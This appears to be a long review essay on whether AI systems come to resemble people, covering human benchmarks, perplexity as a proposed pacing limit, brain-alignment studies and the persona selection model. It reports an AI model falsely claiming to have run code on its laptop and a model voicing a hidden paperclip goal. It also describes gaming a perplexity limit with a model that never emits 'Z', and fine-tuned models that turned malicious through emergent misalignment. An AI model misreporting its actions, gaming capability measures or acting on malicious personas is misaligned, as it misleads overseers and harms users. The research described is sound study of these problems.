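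Progress in computer Go came about twenty years after chess, and AlphaGo Zero eventually mastered the game without learning from human games. In the 1970s, a US defence research agency sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract, while others used statistical models that needed much more computation. The statistical models won. In computer vision, researchers first tried to detect edges and simple solid shapes, but neural networks that learn which features to detect have replaced those methods.

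If a system counts as more human-like the more it relies on its designers' picture of human thinking, then on Sutton's account the correlation *r* between test scores and human-likeness is positive over a typical research project and negative over decades. A researcher who keeps the best of ten variants this year may well keep the most human-inspired one, but the field will still abandon that whole approach later. Testing chess programs against human performance didn't prevent this, because the tests measured only how good the programs were at winning.

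Sutton warns against building in "how we think we think", and people may be wrong about how they think. A chess player can recite maxims about open files without knowing how a good move came to mind, and a listener knows almost nothing about how she separates one word from the next. The systems that lost may therefore have been no closer to the human mind than the ones that won. Their failure shows that designers' ideas about thinking are a poor basis for building machines, but it leaves open whether a system that learns for itself will end up with some of the inner workings that people have and no designer could have written down.

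The winners also kept some human and biological ingredients. Grandmasters helped IBM's engineers choose Deep Blue's openings and the features it used to judge a position. Sutton acknowledges that modern vision networks still have convolution built in. Convolution applies the same small pattern detector all over an image, an idea that goes back to studies of the visual system in cats. More importantly, language models absorb human knowledge from their training text, even though their designers put in hardly any rules of grammar, as Sutton recommends. In a 2025 interview, Sutton called this dependence on human text a weakness and said that systems that learn from their own experience will overtake language models. So we can't clearly predict from the lesson how human-like a language model will be.

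Sutton still takes a human ability as the standard. He wants systems that can "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", but he rejects human ideas about how to achieve that ability.

### People as a unit of measurement

The neural networks that came to dominate AI in the 2010s were not meant to copy the brain closely. Dietrich and colleagues point out that when many AI researchers turned to neural networks in the 1980s, they used simplified neurons based on a model from 1943 and took little from the neuroscience of the time. In deep learning, as the new work with large networks became known, researchers again compared their systems with people, but mainly to have a score to beat.

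ImageNet, a contest in recognising what photographs show, is a good example. To find out how well a person would do, Andrej Karpathy practised and then labelled 1,500 of the test images. He had five guesses for each image and was wrong on 5.1% of them. A second person, with less practice, was wrong on about 12% of a smaller sample. In early 2015 a Microsoft team reduced the error to 4.94% and announced in its paper's title that it had surpassed human-level performance, which meant Karpathy's score. Karpathy's mistakes also differed from those of the leading network of 2014. He confused breeds of dog and forgot that some of the thousand categories existed, whereas the network had more trouble with small or thin objects and colour-filtered photographs.

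The same year, the company DeepMind reported a system that had learned to play 49 Atari video games from the screen image and the score. Points in one game mean nothing in another, so the researchers converted each result into a human-normalised score:

(agent − random) / (human − random)

Here "agent" is the system's points, "random" is what a player gets by pressing buttons at random, and "human" is a person's points. If random play earns 10 points, a person earns 60 and the agent earns 85, the score is (85 − 10) / (60 − 10) = 75 / 50, or 150%. Random play always scores 0% and the person 100%. The person was a professional games tester who had practised each game for about two hours, while the system had the equivalent of about 38 days of play on each. The formula uses only the points earned, so it doesn't reflect how long either of them practised or how they played.

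On a single game, the human score cannot affect which of several variants ranks highest, so a developer who picks the top scorer would make the same choice without it. If the person had scored 35 points instead of 60, the agent's score would rise from 150% to 300%, but every other agent's score would also double and the ranking would stay the same.

The human score does matter when developers average over many games, and it can then lead them away from human-likeness. Ten extra points add 20 percentage points to a system's score if the person beats random play by 50 points, but 200 if the person beats it by only 5. A developer who wants a high average therefore has a reason to work on games at which people are barely better than chance. DeepMind's system scored over 2,500% on a pinball game and 0% on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to find keys and avoid traps for a long time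 before earning any points. To limit this effect, researchers often report the median score across games as well.

### General intelligence, by comparison with people

As systems became more versatile, developers began to state their goal as artificial general intelligence (AGI). Most definitions of AGI refer to people. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Dietrich and colleagues cite an earlier version of the idea from the computer scientist Nils Nilsson, who wanted machines able to do every job that people are paid to do. Both versions use human work as the list of tasks and human performance as the standard. Neither specifies how the machine must work, except where that would matter to an employer.

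*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, draws more on human psychology. It defines AGI as matching or exceeding the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten equally weighted abilities, including reading and writing, mathematics, working memory, visual processing and speed. GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, scored a little over half of the total required for AGI. The list of abilities follows a theory that psychologists developed by finding which intelligence-test tasks the same people tend to do well at. It therefore reflects how abilities vary among humans, and a machine's abilities might group quite differently.

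This definition pays some attention to method. A model's inability to store new memories may go unnoticed if it keeps an enormous amount of text in its context window while it works. Hendrycks and colleagues regard this as a workaround for a missing ability. But their definition requires only the ability, so a machine could presumably earn full marks for memory without storing anything the way a brain does.

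The research organisation METR measures the difficulty of tasks, mostly in software, by timing skilled people on them. It runs AI agents on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the time people needed. The agent's time horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%. An agent with a horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the agent itself may need only ten minutes. Unlike the human score in a single Atari game, these times can affect which agent ranks higher, because they determine how much credit an agent gets for each kind of task. An agent that did well on tasks that take people a long time but badly on quick ones would fit the curve poorly. But the result still depends only on whether the agent completed each task.

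FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition released in October 2026, grades an AI system's changes to a software project on whether the project's maintainer, the person responsible for its code, would merge them. Maintainers turn down working code if it is hard to read, changes more than necessary or ignores the project's conventions. A system can improve its score by writing code as a considerate colleague would, so the measure favours some human-like behaviour. It does so because people have to live with the result, as with the care robot that Brooks imagined. It grades only the code that the maintainer sees, not how the system arrived at it.

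### A measure that needs no human score

Premise 3 says that developers take their measure of progress from humans because they have no other example. But one of the most important measures in language modelling involves no comparison with human performance at all. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage it has not seen before and gives a probability for each next token, a token being a word or part of a word. If *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then

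loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*, and perplexity = e^loss.

Suppose a passage has two tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. The perplexity is 4, meaning the predictions were as uncertain, on average, as a choice among four equally likely options. Perfect prediction would give a perplexity of 1. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so the two fall together.

This calculation doesn't include a human score, which would be a poor target. When Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had people play the same guessing game in 2022, even small language models of the time did better. Developers have kept lowering the loss long after passing the human level. The calculation still depends on people, because most of the text that models learn to predict is human writing.

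In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed making perplexity the industry's common yardstick, and published OpenAI's own figures as a first step. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes the techniques of modern AI as mostly harnessing an intelligence that comes from training a good predictor on a very large body of data. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central proposal, which is that developers would commit to staying within agreed limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. With natural logarithms, that is a perplexity of about 2, equivalent to the uncertainty of a coin toss at each token.

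A week later, OpenAI's leaders presented a version of the idea publicly. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want laboratories to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards before each increase. So the limit's purpose is still defined in relation to people, even though the proposed measure doesn't require a human score.

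Perplexity is hard to compare across developers. Davidmanheim objects that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes each token easier to predict. If a model gives a word a probability of 1/16, its perplexity on that word is 16 when the word is a single token. If the word is two tokens with a probability of 1/4 each, the perplexity is only 4, though the probability of the whole word is still 1/16. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an outside body could fairly easily create a shared set of texts for testing every company. They worry more about cheating. A developer could train an extremely capable model never to produce the letter Z. The first Z in the test would then have a probability of zero and make the perplexity infinite, so the model would appear incapable and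 comply with any limit. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic in December by publishing its loss curve and offering to collaborate on shared measures. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, because loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, explains another of Anthropic's concerns, that a limit on pretraining would give laboratories a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

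OpenAI's figures support the objection that loss is an incomplete measure of capability. Lorica compares two of its models, GPT-4o and o3, whose pretraining losses were roughly the same. GPT-4o scored 127 for overall capability and o3 scored 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. A developer who judged models by perplexity alone would have seen almost none of that progress. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

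Perplexity also gives little idea of what a model will be able to do. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss, and Pachocki admits he doesn't know which ones will come next. Developers can track pretraining progress without a human score, but to find out whether a model can do a programmer's work, they still have to test it on that work.

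## Do models work more like human brains as they score higher?

ImageNet accuracy, Atari scores and perplexity don't measure how a system works inside. If premise 4 is right, systems that developers select by such scores should still come to work more like people. Neuroscientists have been testing this for more than a decade, mostly because they want models of the brain, and many hoped that AI engineers would produce better ones as a by-product.

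### The case for convergence

In 2010, Jacob Cannell assumed that a design loosely inspired by the brain would be reasonably efficient. His 2022 essay *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, also known as "LOVE in a simbox", goes much further, arguing that deep learning is reverse-engineering the brain, often by accident, because efficient designs for intelligence all turn out much alike.

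Cannell thinks brains are about as efficient as physics allows, so any redesign that improved them in one respect would make them worse in another. Evolution arrived at similar general-purpose learning systems in distant lineages, including vertebrates and invertebrates, and then enlarged them. On this account, the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain with no special ingredient.

Cannell argues that computer hardware is also becoming more like the brain. A graphics processor of 2022 could do about 10¹⁵ operations a second but fetch only about 10¹² bytes from memory in that time, so programmers had to find ways to use each number they fetched about a thousand times. Brains avoid this problem because synapses, the connections between neurons, both store information and compute with it. Cannell expects chips to move towards that arrangement, and the programs that run well on them to become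 more brain-like.

Cannell adds that the most successful ideas in deep learning were mostly brain mechanisms that engineers copied or rediscovered. One example is attention, which lets a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) draw on relevant earlier words. He considers it equivalent to synapses that change strength quickly. He also expects AI systems to learn from human culture, so he concludes that artificial general intelligence will be "familiar and anthropomorphic" and will share most human biases.

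Like Pope's argument, this one doesn't depend on developers using humans as their standard. If better scores require more efficient and therefore more brain-like designs, the correlation *r* between test scores and human-like inner workings will be positive for almost any demanding test.

But a design is only efficient for particular materials and surroundings. *Blog post review*, a largely sympathetic response to the essay, accepts that evolution probably found the most efficient way to train intelligent agents in the environments it had. AI researchers can create environments that evolution never had. The reviewer also thinks Cannell has "gone overboard in expecting AIs to resemble humans", citing his worry that AI systems raised in a simulated world might invent religions with a divine judgement. (They might then behave well only because they believed someone was watching, which would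 spoil the test.)

Until hardware itself becomes brain-like, the pursuit of efficiency can also make designs less like the brain. Brains rely heavily on recurrence, meaning loops that feed a network's activity back into it. By Cannell's own account, transformers, the most successful design of the past decade, gave up most of this recurrence so that graphics processors could handle about a thousand steps of a text at once.

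The argument also depends on the brain being a general learner rather than a collection of inherited special-purpose parts. As evidence for this, Cannell points out that brain regions that normally process vision can learn to process echoes instead. But damage to one region can leave a person permanently unable to recognise faces, and in most people's brains, much the same regions handle the same functions. A system that doesn't inherit this layout is less likely to develop it.

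Researchers can directly check one of Cannell's claims, that the match between artificial neural networks (ANNs) and the brain regions they model "generally increases with ANN size and performance".

### How to measure the resemblance

One way to compare a network with a brain is to predict the brain's activity from the network's. Researchers show the same pictures to an animal and a network, and record the responses of the animal's neurons and the network's units. They use some of the pictures to find the weighted sum of units that best reproduces each neuron's response, then use the same weights to predict the responses to the remaining pictures. They correlate these predictions with the recordings. A neuron's response to the same picture varies from one showing to the next, so even a perfect model would not reach a correlation of 1. Researchers correct for this by dividing the correlation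 by the highest one the noise allows. If the correlation is 0.4 and the highest possible is 0.8, the network scores 0.5.

A high score means that weighted sums of the network's activations predict the neurons' responses well. The network may compute those activations in a completely different way from the brain.

The other method, error consistency, needs no recordings. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, used it to find out whether networks and people fail on the same pictures. Two systems agree on an item if both get it right or both get it wrong. Accurate systems will often agree by chance, so the measure subtracts that:

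k = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two systems are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of items and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they will agree on 68% by chance. If they agree on 84%, then k = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. A k of 1 means they fail on exactly the same items, and a k of 0 means their errors overlap only as much as chance predicts.

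This measures behaviour, but it bears on inner workings because systems that work the same way should find the same items difficult. Finding the same items difficult doesn't prove that two systems work the same way, however. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with Quicksort and Mergesort, two computer programs that sort lists by different methods but always give the same result.

The measure also becomes harder to interpret as accuracy rises. If people get 80% right and a system gets 95%, they would agree on 77% of items by chance. They can agree on at most 85%, which happens when people miss every item the system misses, so k cannot exceed about 0.35. A system with a perfect score always has a k of 0, and *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) notes that k must approach 0 as accuracy approaches 100%. A decline in k at high accuracy may therefore reveal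 little about how the system works.

### Networks that recognise objects

Early results supported convergence. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) describes how Yamins and colleagues compared networks with neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a part of the primate brain important for recognising objects. A network trained only to classify pictures matched these neurons better than one trained specifically to predict their responses. Other researchers then set up Brain-Score, a public leaderboard where anyone can submit a network for comparison with unpublished brain and behavioural data.

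An early Brain-Score analysis found a correlation of 0.92 between networks' accuracy on ImageNet and how well they predicted activity in the inferotemporal cortex, though the correlation was weaker among the best networks. This estimate of *r* strongly supports premise 4, but it comes from networks that differed a great deal. A single developer usually chooses between much more similar variants, for which the correlation may be different.

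Error consistency gave a less encouraging result. Geirhos and colleagues tested CORnet-S, a brain-inspired network with recurrence that had achieved the best Brain-Score results up to then. They used 1,280 pictures in which an object had the surface texture of something else, and compared its errors with those of people and of two ordinary networks, ResNet-50 and AlexNet:

| Pair | Error consistency k |
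|---|---|
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |
| Two people | 0.331 |
| AlexNet and a person | 0.080 |
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.066 |

Although CORnet-S was a leading network at predicting brain responses, it made almost the same mistakes as ResNet-50, and its mistakes were no more human than those of AlexNet, from 2012. The researchers also compared sixteen standard networks with people on four kinds of picture. More accurate networks made more human-like errors on silhouettes but less human-like errors on ordinary photographs. On line drawings and pictures with the wrong texture, accuracy made no detectable difference to how human-like the errors were.

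A larger study the next year found some progress. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 networks with 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures, including sketches, silhouettes and blurred images. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second. The best networks were now more accurate than people on most of the sets, but they still made different errors from people. In many cases this difference shrank when developers trained networks on ten to a thousand times as many pictures.

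Then the trend in brain prediction seemed to reverse. In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) tested 135 networks on recordings from 95 neurons in two monkeys. The monkeys looked at different points in each picture, so the researchers could map which parts made the neurons respond. Networks that scored higher on ImageNet were worse at predicting these responses. One with an accuracy of 84.9% predicted them no better than one with 74.3%. The maps showed that the monkeys' neurons responded strongly to faces, objects and things that usually appear with a face, while the best-matching units in a highly accurate network responded strongly to the background, which may explain the worse predictions.

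Each monkey saw only 14 pictures, which is too few to support a general claim well, but the group found the same pattern in three other sets of recordings on the Brain-Score website. Their 2025 paper reports that, for one of these sets, the fit improved as ImageNet accuracy rose to about 70%, then worsened. At that turning point, the best networks explained roughly half of the variation in the neurons' responses. EVA-02, a network from 2023 that outperforms people on ImageNet, matched the inferotemporal cortex only as well as a network from 2019.

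The group found a similar rise and fall when they compared networks with people. In an online game called ClickMe, players marked the parts of a picture that helped them recognise the object. The researchers then worked out which parts mattered most to each network. Agreement with the players rose with accuracy up to a point, where the closest network captured about half the variation in what the players marked. Agreement then fell steeply as more accurate networks began to use features such as background textures and even watermarks.

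For their 2023 study, Linsley and colleagues trained six networks on ImageNet with an added penalty for relying on different parts of a picture from those the players had marked. These networks predicted the responses of the monkeys' neurons better than the best of the 135 others, and the researchers report that the method does not reduce accuracy. This gives premise 4 only limited support, because the researchers had built human-likeness into the training, and a developer who looked only at accuracy would have had no reason to do so.

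Martin Schrimpf, who had led the development of Brain-Score, found a plateau where Linsley's group found a decline. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, compared more than 600 networks with eight sets of recordings from monkeys and people. In its simplest form, the curve that they fitted is

S = E − A × X^(−α)

where S is the brain-prediction score, X is the amount of training (or the size of the network), and E, A and α are constants. As X grows, S approaches E but never passes it. If α were 0.3, for instance, ten times as much training would halve the remaining distance to E. More accurate networks still tended to score higher, but the differences became very small near the top.

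Differences in study design may explain some of the disagreement. Most of the 600 networks came from a single controlled series, and the researchers averaged over several brain areas and both species. Linsley and colleagues used published networks trained in very different ways, focused on one brain area in monkeys, and followed the trend among the best-matching networks at each level of accuracy. For the most accurate networks, *r* is close to 0 in one study and negative in the other, both far below 0.92.

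Gokce and colleagues also trained networks partly on brain recordings. In one network, this raised the average brain-prediction score from 0.529 to 0.535, while accuracy on ImageNet fell from 78.3% to 76.9%. In four other networks, the score also rose and accuracy also fell. A developer choosing by accuracy alone would keep the original, less brain-like version of each network.

### Has the ruler run out?

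A plateau could mean that networks have stopped becoming more brain-like, or that the measure no longer detects further gains. Gokce and colleagues found that scores rose steadily as they used more recordings to fit the weights. For four of the datasets, their extrapolated curves even reach a perfect score with enough recordings. Part of the shortfall therefore comes from a shortage of brain data.

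Predicting brain activity is also a poor way to tell networks apart. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) compared many vision models with human brain scans and found that very different models scored about the same. In most visual areas, the best models predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did. This is probably because a weighted sum of a network's many units can fit the recordings even if the network doesn't work much like the brain. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) split the brain's response into separate components and checked which of them a model recovered. A model could score well overall despite mismatches in the components.

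Models' behaviour may follow a different course from their ability to predict brain activity. In an earlier study of the same series of networks, *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024), Gokce and Schrimpf found that as models grew larger, their behaviour continued to become more like that of primates after their match with neurons had levelled off. This makes it harder to infer one kind of resemblance from the other.

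In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 models, including some large commercial ones, on 80 silhouettes that ten people had already tried to identify. Thirty-four of the models were more accurate than the people, but only four of those matched people's errors as closely as the people matched one another's. Of these four, Claude Opus 4.6 was the closest match. The other 30 typically reached about 78% of the level of agreement between people.

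The rank correlation between accuracy and error consistency (k) was 0.38, so more accurate models tended to make errors more like people's, but with many exceptions. Accuracy doesn't determine k, as Athreya and Malladi argue, but it does limit how high k can go, and that limit may explain some of the shortfall among the most accurate models.

Other comparisons also find a gap. *HumanVQA* (2026) asked people and models questions about pictures, and the closest match between a model and a group of people had a k of about 0.4. The k between one participant and the rest was 0.63 when people knew in advance what to look for. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) found that one person's mistakes in classifying distorted pictures predict another person's mistakes better than they predict a model's.

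### Language models and readers

People read predictable words faster than unexpected ones, so their reading times can be compared with a language model's predictions. If a model gives a word the probability *p*, the word's surprisal is −ln *p*. A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 0.69, and one with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 2.08. A model's loss is its average surprisal per token, so developers who reduce perplexity also reduce average surprisal. If a model's probabilities resemble a reader's expectations, the reader should slow down where surprisal is high.

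Until about 2021, most studies found that better language models predicted reading times better. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found the opposite among larger models. They first used simple facts, such as word length, to predict the reading times of 181 people who read stories and the eye movements of ten people who read newspaper editorials. They then measured how much adding a model's surprisal improved the predictions. They tested 17 models from three families, ranging from 124 million to 66 billion parameters. In every family, each larger model improved the predictions less than the one before.

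The larger models predicted nouns, adjectives and especially names better than human readers do. A model trained on far more text than a person could read may be nearly certain which surname follows a politician's first name, while an ordinary reader still needs a moment to take it in. The models' surprisal was too low at such words, so the predicted reading times were too short.

In a follow-up, *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, Oh and Schuler (2023) compared models at different stages of training and found that most predicted reading times best after about two billion tokens. Training made the models' expectations more human-like up to that point and less so afterwards. This reconciles the older studies with the newer ones, and it is a real case of an *r* that starts positive and becomes negative. The turn comes early, since one of the model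 families in the 2022 study had trained on an estimated 180 billion tokens, about ninety times as many.

*The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) rejects the explanation that the decline occurred because the larger models had seen the test passages during training. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) suggests that models first learn broad statistics of the language, much as people do, and later come to reflect peculiarities of their training data and design. The models that best predicted reading times behaved rather like n-gram models, an old technique that predicts each word from the few words before it.

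*Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (Lin and Schuler, 2025) found a similar pattern in functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in the blood. Surprisal from larger models gave worse predictions for scans of 78 people listening to stories and for scans of people reading short passages, although the trend was less regular than for reading times.

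Studies that use a model's internal activity instead of its surprisal often find the reverse. The review *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) reports research in which the fit with the brain rose with the logarithm of model size, so each tenfold increase in size brought the same improvement. The two results are compatible because surprisal is a single number for each word, while a model's internal activity consists of thousands, and researchers can give more weight to those that match the brain. A large model may therefore contain something like a reader's expectations and still make predictions that no reader would.

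Even this improvement seems to level off. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) found a plateau at about three billion connections in several families of models. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) used scans of 112 people who listened to *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French, and found no consistent gain from 7 billion to 14 billion connections. Post-training may help in a way that added size does not. *Do Large Language Models Think Like the Brain?* (2025) found that training in following instructions improved both performance and the match with the brain among 14 open models.

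All of these models are small by current standards. Outside researchers can't record the internal activity of the leading commercial models, so nobody has published equivalent measurements for the systems most people use.

### Do models converge on each other or on people?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as models improve, they represent the world in increasingly similar ways, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. The name refers to Plato's idea that the things people see are shadows of a deeper reality. Pictures and text both come from the same world, so models that get better at either should arrive at similar descriptions of it. One test is whether two models treat the same things as similar. If a vision model places a photograph of a wolf close to one of a husky, a language model should place the photographs'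 captions close together too.

The brain also learns from this world, so the hypothesis suggests that models should become more like it as they improve. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* tested this prediction against published brain studies. Several supported it because larger models matched the brain better, but some results complicate this. For example, giving a model a larger internal state without improving its performance can worsen its match with the brain.

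The vision studies show that models can become more alike while still differing from people. In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues found the highest error consistency, 0.793, between two networks from different families, one with 18 layers and the other with 121. On all three kinds of altered picture, networks agreed with one another more than people agreed with one another, but on two of the three, most networks agreed with people barely more than chance would predict. Gokce and colleagues found that different designs approached similar brain-prediction scores as training increased, but those scores fell well short of a perfect match.

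Shared training data could explain this. The networks in the 2020 study all learned from ImageNet's labelled photographs, so they could make the same mistakes without being alike in other ways. Children, by contrast, see moving objects from many angles, handle them, and rarely hear them labelled. Linsley and colleagues think that training closer to this experience might produce more human-like vision, though smaller attempts have had mixed results. Language models also share much of their training data, but people wrote most of that text, so language models that become more alike could also become more like people in ways that networks trained on photographs would not.

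Even if models' inner workings did converge on the brain's, the models might still not behave like people. A transformer with random connection strengths has the same structure as a trained one but writes gibberish. A torturer and a nurse behave very differently, though their brains are alike by nearly every measure in these studies. If people and AI systems share a structure because it is useful for almost any task, finding it in a system does little to predict what the system will do.

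Many AI systems also contain more than the model. Developers can run fifty copies of it at once, give each copy different instructions, let them check one another's work and connect them all to a calculator. No single brain is set up this way, so the system might work quite unlike a person even if each copy of the model imitated the human cortex well.

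## How much human resemblance comes from training on human writing?

In one experiment, a Claude model ran a small vending-machine business and told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Probably no test would have rewarded this claim. The model more likely learned it from its training text, where almost everyone who promises a delivery has a body and wears clothes. This fits Pope's second reason for expecting human-like AI, which was that people supply the material a system learns from, whatever its developers compare it with.

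### From predicting text to playing a character

In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who all work at Anthropic, turned this idea into an account of how AI assistants come about. They credit earlier writers with most of the ideas in it.

On this account, a model first learns about people in pretraining, because it can't predict human writing well without some grasp of who is writing and about whom. Suppose a story says that Linda asked her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wanted the job himself. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to keep track of what Linda believes and what David wants. The base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it by having David write a lukewarm reference. Marks and colleagues compare such a model to an author and use the term "personas" for the characters it has learned to simulate.

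A base model can already work as a crude assistant. The developer gives it a document formatted as a conversation between a user and an "Assistant", and the model adds the reply that character would probably give. Post-training then makes helpful and accurate replies more likely. According to the persona selection model, this determines what kind of character the Assistant is, but the Assistant is still a character. Users therefore interact mainly with the character rather than the network that produces it, much as a reader can discuss Hamlet's motives without attributing them to Shakespeare.

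Some of the evidence comes from how assistants talk about themselves. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our biology". OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own laptop and to have miscopied numbers from the screen.

Assistants also express emotions. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did. A developer who selected for success at the game would have selected against this panic. Marks and colleagues also know of nothing in Claude's post-training that would directly reward emotional expressions. This is good evidence that the developers' tests did not cause them, but an indirect reward is hard to rule out because people who rate replies may prefer a warm tone.

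Researchers have also looked inside the models by splitting a network's activity into features, patterns that tend to appear with a particular concept. Some features are active when a person in the training text is being sarcastic or secretive, and artificially strengthening one of them makes the Assistant behave the same way. Other researchers found a direction in the network's activity that separates the Assistant from other characters. The same direction exists in the base model, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. Marks and colleagues warn that features left over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case researchers would overestimate how common they are.

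These findings concern inner workings, but they differ in kind from the brain comparisons. They show that a model represents the Assistant much as it represents people in its training text, which could be true even of a network that had nothing in common with a brain.

Anthropic puts the conclusion more strongly on its website. Although the company trains Claude to be warm and to have a good character, *The persona selection model* describes human-like behaviour as the default and adds, "We wouldn't know how to train an AI assistant that's not human-like". Anthropic means human-like in personality and conversation, not in abilities, and the same page leaves open whether the system behind the character is human-like at all.

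Human writing also contains many characters who aren't human. Researchers began a reply for Claude Opus 4 with the thought that it should be careful not to reveal its secret goal, and let the model continue. It wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example in stories and essays about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that post-training had encouraged this goal. The model had apparently completed the sentence as a fictional AI would. Training on human writing can therefore make a system resemble people's ideas about machines as well as people.

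### What insecure code implies about its writer

The best-known evidence for the persona selection model is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. (A model is misaligned if it pursues something other than what its developers or users intend.) The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. These were 6,000 requests for programming help, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that this did not happen when the code was secure, or when the requests presented the insecure code as educational.

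Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They tested the models on 44 questions and counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed an intention to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on incorrect advice about cars suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Bad examples were enough to cause misalignment when they made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code data. Fine-tuning on about 120 examples of secure code almost completely reversed the effect.

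Marks and colleagues explain this by asking what kind of person would give the answers in the training examples. An invented calculation shows how the reasoning works. Suppose that a model's expectations about the Assistant are 90% that it is a careful programmer, 9% that it is a careless one and 1% that it is malicious. Suppose also that these three would put an unexplained flaw into a piece of code with probabilities of 0.1%, 5% and 50%. Multiplying each expectation by the matching probability, and rescaling so that the results add up to 100%, gives:

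| The Assistant is | At first | After one flawed answer | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| careful | 90% | 9% | under 0.1% |
| careless | 9% | 43% | 8% |
| malicious | 1% | 48% | 92% |

Suppose instead that the user asks for insecure code, perhaps to teach a class. All three programmers would probably supply it, so the answer is no evidence about which of them the Assistant is, and the expectations stay at 90%, 9% and 1%. The same code can therefore have a very different effect when the user has asked for it. Developers use this in a technique called inoculation prompting, in which they change the request in the training examples so that the unwanted behaviour looks like obedience. Anthropic compares this to a child who learns to play a bully in a school play without learning to bully.

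The calculation can't be literally right. If it were, hardly any doubt would remain after 6,000 flawed answers, yet the fine-tuned models gave malicious answers only some of the time. Marks and colleagues themselves think the evidence is too weak to treat fine-tuning purely as updating expectations.

A reader of their post raised the more basic objection that the explanation would have fitted the opposite result equally well. Most insecure code comes from well-meaning programmers who don't know better, so if the fine-tuned model had become a bad programmer, supporters of the persona selection model could have said that they expected it. The training examples weaken this objection somewhat. In a typical one, the user supplies a nearly finished program with a gap to fill, and the answer puts a vulnerability in the gap for no apparent reason, which looks more like sabotage than ignorance. Still,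 the objection is a good reason to be wary of explanations that people construct after seeing a result.

Wang and colleagues found more direct evidence. They compared the internal features of GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, and identified ten that strongly controlled the misalignment. The most important one was active mainly in training text where morally questionable characters were speaking. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Several of the other features were related to sarcasm and satire. The fine-tuning seems to have brought out characters that the model already knew from human writing.

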